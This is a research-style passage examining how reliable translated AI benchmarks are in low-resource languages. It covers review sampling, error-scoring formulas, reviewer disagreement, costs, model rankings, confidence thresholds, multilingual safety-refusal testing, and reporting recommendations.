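Validators changed 4.9% of the items in Sesotho, a language of southern Africa, but 65.3% in Shona, the main language of Zimbabwe. The Sesotho translator may have been better, or the Sesotho validator may have been less strict.

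Edit counts in Global MMLU are similarly ambiguous. Professional editors changed an average of 789 items per language and volunteers changed 362, but Singh and colleagues warn that this difference probably reflects the time and resources each group had, not the quality of the drafts. A language reviewed by volunteers needed only 50 human-translated items, out of about 14,000, to be included. Another 16 languages had no human review. They include eight of the 13 that the team classes as low-resource, among them Shona, Hausa and Igbo.

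The most complete check was in Kyrgyz, a Turkic language of Central Asia. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) translated four English benchmarks with two AI models and compared the outputs. Nineteen students and four supervisors, all native speakers, then edited and verified every item. The team also back-translated some items and spot-checked 10% of the entries.

### What a clean sample proves

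If 5% of the items in a translated test are faulty, a reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen items would find nothing wrong about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The same calculation shows how bad a test could still be after a clean review. If n items contain no fault, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 items, p is about 14%. The table gives p for larger samples, along with the chance of finding at least one fault when 5% or 1% of the items are faulty.

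| Items reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if none is faulty | Chance of finding a fault if 5% are faulty | Chance of finding a fault if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% | 63% |
| 280 | 1% | Almost 100% | 94% |

MMLU-ProX averages about 845 items per discipline. Even if the translators had found no fault in the 20 they read from a discipline, about 118 of its items could still have been faulty. The 280 items together give much more information about the test as a whole, but a discipline can be bad on its own, as law was in Yoruba.

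The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the items they read. If they notice only half, a test with 5% faulty items has a 60% chance of passing a 20-item review, and the highest plausible error rate after a clean review doubles to 28%.

Average scores can hide faults that reviewers noticed. If translators give 15 of 20 items the top score of 5 and the other five the lowest score of 1, the average is 4, which Xuan and colleagues treat as a sign of accurate translation. The average accuracy scores were 4.06 in Yoruba and 4.14 in Wolof. These averages could mean that nearly every item had a small flaw or that a minority were useless. The second case is much worse for a benchmark, because small flaws often leave the answer unchanged.

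### What a quality score of 90% means

FLORES required a score of 90%, but *Languages Still Left Behind* found no detailed definition of that score in the original paper. Its audit therefore used two formulas. The first counts sentences:

sentence score = (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major) ÷ (3 × all sentences)

Here each sentence counts once, as correct or by the severity of its errors, and a sentence with a critical error earns nothing. The second formula follows the MQM scheme and divides by the number of words:

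word score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

The sentence score and the word score can differ greatly. If a text has 100 sentences of 20 words, with one minor error in each, the sentence score is 67%, but the word score is 95%. If every sentence instead had a critical error, making it unusable for readers, the word score would still be 50%.

For each of four languages, one native speaker with a university background compared the first 50 sentences of a recent edition of FLORES with the English:

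| Language | Correct sentences, out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Sentence score | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

Only Asante Twi reached 90%, and only on the word score. By the sentence score, all four languages failed.

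One Jinghpaw sentence appears to come from the same protest story as the Whitehall sentence. In English, the police ask the protesters to return to the pavement because the right to protest has to be balanced against the growing traffic. In Jinghpaw, the police tell people to move sideways and organize the houses that blocked the way. A question about why the police stepped in would have no correct answer in the Jinghpaw passage.

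The audit is small, and it used the first 50 sentences rather than a random sample. With only one annotator per language, nobody can tell how strict each one was. In South Azerbaijani, the most common fault was spelling, and the annotator consistently objected to a missing invisible character between certain letters, although writers of the language vary in how they use it. These doubts matter less for Jinghpaw, where 49 of 50 sentences had errors, because a sample of 50 can easily show that a test is bad, even though it is too small to show that one is nearly free of faults.

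The Jinghpaw result shows that the original FLORES review could approve a language's translations even when a native speaker would reject them. It does not mean that FLORES is equally poor in every language. In Zulu, reviewers later corrected about a fifth of the sentences, many of them for minor faults.

### An audit of Icelandic tests

Icelandic has few speakers but more digital text than most languages of its size. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined twelve tests that developers use to compare models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, read between 20 and 250 items from each test and labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed.

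The machine-translated HellaSwag was the worst. None of the three reviewers labelled any of its 250 sampled items valid, and they rated almost all of them severely flawed. Less than 10% of the machine-translated MMLU sample was valid, but that sample had only 28 items.

People translated Winogrande into Icelandic and adapted it to Iceland, and a sample of 109 items contained no severely flawed ones. By the formula above, up to 2.7% of the test could still be severely flawed, a far lower share than in any of the machine-translated tests.

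Machine translations of a benchmark can vary widely in quality, even when the same model produces them. The linguists found severe flaws in 37% of the items in one version of ARC translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 7% of the items in another. In the worse version, a question about protists, a group of mostly single-celled organisms, became one about antibodies, with the rest of the technical phrase left in English. Another item, which anyone reading it would have removed, is just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

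The better version had a different problem. It replaced English names with Icelandic ones, which usually makes an item more natural, but it also turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about the process he invented to reduce bacteria in milk. A reader would catch this error, but a program that checks whether names are consistent within an item would miss it.

The labels do not measure how much these faults change scores. The linguists used "severely flawed" for both wrong answers and clumsy machine translation, which a strong model may still understand. They also knew that some of the tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. Even so, the results are a warning for Quechua and Zulu, where machine translators probably make more errors than in Icelandic.

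### When the translators use a machine

The Icelandic part of Belebele also did badly, although its developers said they had used no machine translation. In one item, all the options are countries or similar places, but the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that no fluent translator would make this mistake and conclude that the translators used machine translation at least some of the time.

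This error may puzzle an Icelandic reader, who sees a bird in a list of places, but a model that connects *kalkúnn* with the English word "turkey" may choose it easily.

The Icelandic case has a parallel in FLORES, whose reviewers suspected that many Hausa translations came from a machine because they shared wrong word choices with Google Translate. A developer who pays for human translation to avoid machine errors may therefore get them anyway. Even if the developer bans machine translation, translators paid a fixed sum per item have a good reason to use it.

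Alhanai and colleagues took a more realistic approach, allowing translators and validators to use machine translation if they checked the output and corrected its errors. But the two may use the same program, and if a validator compares a machine translation with output from the same system, the two texts will agree, errors included. This is another possible reason a validator would change only 4.9% of the items.

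### When reviewers disagree

Two evaluators often disagree about what counts as an error. In the African Winogrande, at least one of the two rated 5.3% of the corrected translations completely wrong, but both gave that rating to only 0.2%.

This overlap gives a rough idea of what the evaluators' marks were worth. Assume that every mark was justified, that the evaluators worked independently, and that each noticed the same share p of the wrong items. If N is the share of all items that are wrong, then:

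- Both evaluators mark N × p² of the items, which should equal 0.2%.
- Exactly one evaluator marks 2 × N × p × (1 − p), which should equal 5.1%.

Solving the two equations gives a p of about 7% and an N of about 38%, which would mean that more than a third of the items were completely wrong and each evaluator noticed only one in 14 of them. That is hard to believe, because a validator had already corrected the translations. Most of the disputed marks therefore probably reflect different standards or carelessness rather than errors that the other evaluator overlooked.

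The Icelandic linguists also disagreed, though they had similar training and were working on the same project. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), ranged from 0.22 on HellaSwag to 0.74 on a test of grammatical errors. They all agreed that no HellaSwag item was valid, but not on whether an item was flawed or severely flawed, which matters when a team plans to delete only the severely flawed items.

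Teams can handle disagreement between evaluators in several ways, and each has a drawback. If one objection sends an item back, about 1,560 of the African Winogrande's 29,392 translated items would need a third opinion. If both evaluators must object, only about 60 items go back, and some real errors stay in the test. Averaging the scores avoids choosing between these rules, but a single low rating then has little effect.

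### What careful review still misses

Reviewers usually see the English item beside its translation and judge whether the two match. This makes mistranslations much easier to catch than changes in difficulty, since a correct translation can still be harder or easier than the original. The Zulu passage about pearls, for example, passed its checks but was harder than the English. Most of the Swahili Global MMLU items that Dhar and colleagues tested had shifted in difficulty for AI models, although professionals had translated them.

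Human review had the same limit in Kyrgyz, even though two people worked on every item. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 59.8% on HellaSwag in English and 26.6% in Kyrgyz, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model could read some Kyrgyz, since it scored 75.2% on a reading test written by native speakers. Turatali and colleagues attribute the gap on HellaSwag to "plausibility shifts". Translation can disturb the flow that makes the correct ending stand out from the other three. An editor who checks each ending for accuracy could approve all four and still leave the item without a clear answer. The model's weak reading of Kyrgyz may also explain part of the gap, because HellaSwag texts are more colloquial than the passages in the reading test.

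Reviewers also miss foreign content unless the team asks about it. MMLU-ProX asked its reviewers about accuracy, fluency and completeness, and a question about American law can earn full marks on all three. For Icelandic, the linguists point to an ARC item about why Nevada gets little rain. Even a perfect translation of it would still be a question written for American pupils.

Alhanai and colleagues asked evaluators to judge whether a typical native speaker could find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. One item contrasts two women's opinions of the song "Sandstorm" and asks which of them bought a ticket to a jazz concert. About a fifth of the items had an acceptable translation but failed this test because at least one evaluator did not consider the sentence typical.

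The effect on scores was modest. Across 11 African languages, GPT-4o averaged 3.3 points higher on items that passed review than on items that failed. The difference ranged from -0.6 points in Xhosa to 12.6 in Shona. Some items are odd in any language, so the team also compared the same two groups in English. Correcting for the English difference reduced the average to 3.0 points.

Reviewers also cannot see scoring faults, which appear only when models take the test. In Kyrgyz, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0% on HellaSwag without solved examples in the prompt and 62% with them. Guessing would score about 25%, so a zero almost certainly means the scoring program could not read the model's answers. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, scoring 88% without examples and 13% with them. Turatali and colleagues left out the math test GSM8K because they could not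 separate wrong answers from differences in how models write numbers in Kyrgyz.

The Kyrgyz Winogrande may have a fault that neither the students nor the developers noticed. Each item has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and all 12 commercial models scored between 48% and 58% on a sample of 100 items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 51%, although it reached 95% on BoolQ in Kyrgyz. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 68.3% on the Zulu version of Winogrande. The cause could be the translations, the prompt or the scoring program. A trial run with one strong model would have revealed the problem.

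Reviewers who compare texts also have little reason to question the answer key. Native speakers found the wrong labels in the Hindi and Urdu versions of XNLI when they answered the items themselves.

### Who can do the reviewing?

The ideal reviewer of a chemistry item in Zulu knows chemistry, reads English well and is used to writing about chemistry in Zulu. Few people meet the last condition, because South African schools usually stop teaching in Zulu after Grade 3. A chemist may know only the English term, and a translator who knows Zulu well may not notice that an invented term means something else.

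Adelani and colleagues avoided the problem by translating five MMLU subjects that they considered easier, including geography, international law and elementary mathematics. African schools and universities often teach technical subjects only in English or French. The choice made good translations more likely, but the benchmark does not test how well a model handles medicine or physics in these languages. The translators into Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, which they knew better than English, so the MMLU items had to be translated into French first.

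MMLU-ProX kept all its subjects and relied on a model to translate their terminology. It prompted the model to add an explanation only when the target language had no direct equivalent for a term, as can happen in Wolof and Yoruba. Such an explanation can give away part of the answer, and a reviewer who is a translator but not a subject specialist may not notice.

Even general texts can contain terms that reviewers do not know how to translate. The Jinghpaw and Asante Twi annotators of FLORES did not know how to translate "season" in its sporting sense. The Jinghpaw annotator also knew of no widely accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing or a "net point" in tennis. When no accepted term exists, two good reviewers can prefer different translations without either being wrong.

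The published costs are low compared with those of building AI models:

| Work | Amount | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating XNLI items for IrokoBench | 1,020 items in one language | $550 in South Africa, $356 in Nigeria | About two months for all three tests |
| Translating Winogrande | 3,674 items in each of 8 languages | $15,126 | 3 to 9 days per language |
| Validating these translations | The same items | $9,179 | 4 to 9 days per language |
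| Rating them, with two evaluators | The same items | $4,681 | 3 to 8 days per language |
| Translating three medical parts of MMLU, by a professional firm | 688 items in each of 8 languages | $11,232 | 15 days |
| Rating MMLU-ProX | 280 items in each of 15 languages, twice | Part of a total of almost $80,000 | Over 400 hours |

The $80,000 for MMLU-ProX also covers machine translation and computing. For Winogrande, the two rounds of checking cost almost as much as the translation. Translation and checking together cost about 5 cents a word, roughly what the professional firm charged for the medical items. The Kyrgyz students received course credit.

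Reviewers also had little time per item. Each evaluator of the African Winogrande earned about 8 cents per item. Alhanai and colleagues paid more than the average South African wage, which they give as $7.30, presumably per hour. At that rate, 8 cents pays for less than 40 seconds to read an item and answer questions about its quality and cultural fit. The MMLU-ProX reviewers had about three minutes per item, but the items are difficult and have up to ten options.

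XCOPA had one Quechua translator and no second reader. At the rate Alhanai and colleagues paid their validators, about 31 cents an item, a second person could have checked all 600 items for less than $200. But few people are available to review Quechua translations. The reviewer would have had to know English or rely on a Spanish version, write Eastern Apurímac Quechua in the same spelling as the translator, and be willing to do the work.

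## When is a machine-translated test good enough to use?

A machine-translated test can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another. A test with many faulty items can still show whether a model can read Zulu at all. But a few faulty items can matter if a developer uses the same test to decide when software may act on the model's Zulu answers without asking a person.

### Covering languages that have no other test

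Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran the widest trial of machine translation for this purpose. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024), they used NLLB, a 2022 model from Meta, to translate four tests into 198 languages, including Zulu and Quechua. The tests were XNLI, XCOPA, PAWS-X (which asks whether two similar sentences mean the same thing) and XStoryCloze (which asks which of two endings fits a short story). They then scored three multilingual models, XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101, on the translated tests.

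In languages that had professional translations, scores on the machine-translated and professionally translated versions differed by 2.6 points on average. The languages in which a model did well or badly were also roughly the same in both versions, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. The team concluded that machine translation was a valid alternative for tests of this kind.

They then checked whether the few low-resource languages in the original tests represent the rest, and reported that this selection overstates ability by up to 7%. Some gaps in their detailed results are larger. BLOOMz scored 63.0% in the low-resource languages that XCOPA already covers and 54.3% in the wider set, and its gap on XStoryCloze was 14.9 points. Aya-101 scored 3.0 points lower in the wider set on XCOPA, but slightly higher on the other two tests.

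Some of the gap may come from the translations, because NLLB probably translates the added languages worse. Scores correlated only weakly or moderately with translation quality in most of the ten combinations of model and test, but strongly in two, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.76.

These are XLM-R's scores on the machine-translated tests, in percent:

| Test | Guessing | English original | Swahili | Zulu | Quechua |
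|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 50 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 68.7 |
| XNLI | 33 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 60.0 | 38.1 |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 47.4 |
| XCOPA | 50 | 78.6 | 66.4 | 49.6 | 50.0 |

XLM-R did little or no better than guessing on three of the four Quechua tests. It may have done better on the fourth, PAWS-X, because the paired sentences share most of their words, so a model can compare them without understanding much.

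A score near the guessing level could mean that the model cannot read Quechua or that the translation is not readable Quechua. XCOPA allows a partial check because it also has a human Quechua version. XLM-R scored 49% on the human version, while for the machine version the paper reports 59% in one place and 50% in another. Aya-101 scored 56% on both versions. Equal scores from models that barely read the language are no evidence that the translation is good. Asking a Quechua speaker to answer 50 of the machine-translated items would be far more informative.

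A score well above chance can also overstate a model's ability. Choenni and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older and much simpler kind of neural network, on the English XNLI items. It scored 78.9% in French, compared with 82.9% for XLM-R. A simple baseline is therefore a better point of comparison than chance.

The method suits only some tests. NLLB tended to skip sentences in longer passages and to add invented content to short phrases such as names and dates, and many MMLU options are short phrases. The team warned that their conclusion might hold only for classification tasks like the four they used.

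All of these systems are old. XLM-R dates from 2020, BLOOMz from 2022 and Aya-101 from 2024. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes machine translation for 1,600 languages, about eight times as many as NLLB covers. Better translation systems should make fewer errors, but a stronger model can lose more from each remaining error, because it would have answered the question correctly without the error. The 2.6-point average therefore does not apply to current systems.

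A year later, the same group was more cautious in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni et al., 2025). They again translated four tasks into 198 languages and again found that existing tests overstate models' ability in low-resource languages. But they call machine translation "not yet a fully reliable method" and describe cases in which it gives misleading results. They still recommend using it to track progress where nothing better exists.

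Round-trip tests do not use translated test items. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, the model under test translates 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. A judge model then compares each result with the original and subtracts 1, 5 or 25 points for each error, depending on severity. A text passes with a score of at least 80. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the judge does not need to know the languages in between.

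One translation chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, but none includes Zulu. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, kept 97.0% of texts intact in the chains of high-resource languages. In the chain with Quechua, it apparently kept only 40% intact, and the next best model 15%. These figures are for the whole chain. Four of its five steps go into or out of Quechua or Guarani, so if each of these were equally likely to spoil a text, each would leave about 80% of texts intact (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

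The benchmark's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but only across six models and seven high-resource languages. In Quechua, a model could also pass a step by writing Spanish instead, so someone has to check that the intermediate text is really Quechua.

When the goal is to cover many languages, the evidence supports using machine-translated tests to find large weaknesses and to choose the languages that most need a proper test. A weakness found this way is not valid if speakers of the language cannot answer the translated items either.

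### Ranking models

A ranking survives translation errors if they cost every model about the same. The regression on European languages suggested that they usually do, but the Amsterdam results include a counterexample. These are scores on XStoryCloze, in percent:

| Language | XLM-R, human translation | XLM-R, NLLB | Aya-101, human translation | Aya-101, NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 79 | 79 | 83 | 75 |
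| Russian | 84 | 85 | 90 | 82 |
| Burmese | 71 | 70 | 94 | 86 |
| Swahili | 75 | 76 | 93 | 89 |

Aya-101 lost between 4 and 8 points in these languages, while XLM-R lost almost nothing. This put XLM-R ahead in Basque and Russian, but in Burmese and Swahili Aya-101's lead was too large for the translation to reverse. The team trained XLM-R on English examples and gave Aya-101 only instructions, so this was not a proper ranking, but it shows how a faulty translation can hide a better model's lead.

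The usual alternative to a translated test is to trust the English ranking, which can be worse. Du and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 between their 25 decision models' order on an English leaderboard and their order across 14 languages. The model ranked 17th on the leaderboard came first across the 14 languages. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points compared with English, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. The leaderboard also used different tasks, which explains some of the change in ranking. Even so, a Tamil test with a few points of translation error would have revealed the 11-point difference between the two groups, which was not visible in the English scores.

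Newer pipelines try to reduce the errors by making several translations of each item. Yukhymenko and colleagues compared two main methods:

- In the merging method, a model writes several translations, and an evaluator model combines their best parts into one. With five drafts, this takes six requests per item.
- In the ranking method, a judge model ranks the drafts in several rounds, with each draft appearing once in every position, because judges tend to favor drafts in certain positions. The judge then corrects the winner with the other drafts in view. With five drafts, this takes 11 requests.

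On one set of English–Ukrainian translations, merging raised the average COMET score from 0.827 to 0.843, and ranking raised it to 0.845. The gains on FLORES were smaller. The team also interprets models' higher scores on its new benchmarks as a sign of better quality.

Higher scores are weak evidence of a better translation, because easier wording would also raise them. The translations may also favor models related to the one that produced them, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translated most of the benchmarks and the models tested included Google's Gemma 3. In Bulgarian, however, models did better on an older, professional translation of Winogrande, and the team accepts that some languages and tests still need people.

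The pipeline covers eight Eastern and Southern European languages, but not Zulu or Quechua, so its quality in those two languages is unknown. It depends on a judge that can recognize the best draft. If all five Quechua drafts use the same wrong word, neither merging nor ranking will remove it.

A developer can trust a machine-translated ranking when the models' scores are far apart and the translator is unrelated to any of the models. If the leading models are within a few points of each other, a different translation could change their order.

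### Claiming that a model works equally well in two languages

This claim needs much stronger evidence, because easier wording in a translation can hide a weakness. Suppose a model scores the same in English and Zulu, but easier wording added 6 points to the Zulu score and translation errors removed 2. The model is then 4 points worse at Zulu. When Du and colleagues gave models the same items in both forms, machine translation hid more than half of the gap to English.

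A large gap between a model's scores on the original test and on a good modern machine translation is better evidence that the model is weaker in the target language than a small gap is that it performs equally well in both. Someone must still check the failed items for translation errors.

Chance also adds uncertainty to the measured gap between languages. If a model answers 500 items in both languages, with 25 correct only in English and 25 only in Zulu, the measured gap is zero, but its margin of error is about ±2.8 points. With 2,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would be ±1.4. A developer who wants to claim that the scores differ by less than 2 points needs the larger test, even if every translation is perfect.

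Having people check machine translations removes many of the errors. *PluraMath* translated the 500 problems of the PolyMath benchmark into 18 languages. For each language, a native speaker with at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science chose the translation system and source language after a small trial, then checked the meaning, terminology and formulas of every problem. Nearly half of the languages had a second round of checks.

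| Language | Native speakers | Draft | Problems revised, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odia (eastern India) | 35 million | Sarvam, from English | Fewer than 10 |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 32 million | Gemini, from English | 126 |
| Tatar (Russia) | 5.5 million | DeepL, from Russian | 390 |
| Chuvash (Russia) | 1 million | Gemini, from Russian | 496 |
| Upper Sorbian (Germany) | 13,000 | TartuNLP, from German | 379 |
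| Lower Sorbian (Germany) | 7,000 | TartuNLP, from German | 440 |

The counts include damaged formula code as well as mistranslations, and they depend on how strict each reviewer was. Still, reviewers revised at least three quarters of the drafts in the last four languages, so the unedited translations would have been a poor way to compare languages. The low count for Odia suggests that a system built for the language can do much better, although the reviewer may also have been lenient.

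*PluraMath* does not cover Zulu or Quechua. Its Sorbian and Chuvash versions are the most useful precedents, because universities do not teach mathematics in those languages and reviewers had to deal with unfamiliar terminology. They also show that a test can be checked in full even when a language has few speakers. A full check does not remove the style of machine translation, so a claim of equality also needs natively written items, or at least independent human translations of a sample of the same items.

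### Setting safety thresholds

Some software acts on a model's answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. For each of their 25 models, Du and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers were correct in English, then applied it to the same items in other languages.

In Swahili, 90.6% of the accepted answers were correct, so 94 of every 1,000 were wrong instead of 50. Accuracy across all the Swahili items was 7.3 points lower than in English, but the models' average confidence was only 3.9 points lower. In Tamil, 90.0% of the accepted answers were correct. The next table shows the average rates applied to 10,000 requests.

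| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 8,500 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers among them | 425 | 800 | 300 |
| Requests passed to a person | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

A new threshold restores the accuracy, but the software then passes twice as many Tamil requests to people. Setting a new threshold also requires items in the language with known answers. On average across the languages, accepted answers were 93.7% accurate with 50 such items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

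The source of those items affects how overconfident the models appear. On human translations, the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy, while on the team's language-model translations, both fell by about the same small amount. The two groups contain different tasks and languages, but overconfidence was also lower on the machine translations when the models answered identical items in both forms. A developer who checked the English threshold only on a new machine translation might therefore wrongly conclude that it works everywhere. Natively written requests are safer for this check because real users do not write translated English.

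National AI safety institutes ran into related problems when they tested how well two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refuse harmful requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered English and nine other languages, including Swahili but not Zulu or Quechua. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

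They concluded that literal translation is not enough. They had instructed translators to leave personal names unchanged, but found that English names in a translated prompt mix two languages and make the test less effective. Other prompts no longer worked as tests under another country's laws. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers judged that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was no longer wrong there.

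The institutes also compared an AI judge with human reviewers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Safety scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of English, so an AI judge's errors can be as large as the gap it is supposed to measure.

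Kiswahili was not among the six languages, but the reviewers still found clear mistakes. In one, the judge classified an answer beginning *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. Some Kiswahili answers were in English, mixed the two languages or simply repeated the prompt. A scoring program that counts nonsense as harmless would make a model look safer the worse its Kiswahili is. The institutes added a "not applicable" label partway through for unclear cases.

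Vij and colleagues tested most languages only once and had few reviewers, and the two models are now old. Their results support using translated prompts to look for failures, but not declaring a model safe because it passed. A harmful answer to a sound prompt is a failure no matter who translated the prompt. A safety threshold for Zulu should be based on requests written by Zulu speakers, with Zulu speakers judging the answers.

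### What the authors of a test should publish

*Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that researchers who test multilingual models should adopt evaluation methods from machine translation research. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, a trade press article, researchers at Cohere and Google recommend reporting separate scores for each task and language, with an error analysis, instead of averages alone. Several of the projects above already publish some of the information readers need. *PluraMath* lists the translation system, source language, number of reviewers and number of revised problems for each language. Du and colleagues record the source of every translation, and the safety institutes publish their instructions to translators.

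A fuller list would include the following:

| What to publish | What readers can find out |
|---|---|
| Translation system and version, prompt, and source language | Whether the translator is related to a tested model, and whether the text went through a third language |
| Language variety and spelling standard | Which speakers the test represents |
| The source of each item, and whether a person read or changed it | Whether scores differ between human and machine translations |
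| Reviewers' qualifications, instructions and disagreements | Whether few corrections mean good drafts or a quick review |
| Some items in both human and machine translation, with scores on each | How much the machine version raises or lowers scores |
| Each model's answer to every item | Which items became harder, and whether the scoring program misread answers |
| Scores by language and task, with margins of error and a simple baseline | Whether a model does better than a guess or a much simpler program |
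| Agreement between AI judges and people in each language | Whether automatic scores are reliable there |

Authors should also publish corrections under a new version number. The *PluraMath* reviewers found mistranslations and wrong English answers in the original PolyMath and planned to report them to its developers. If the developers correct the items without changing the version number, a later model may appear better only because the test changed.
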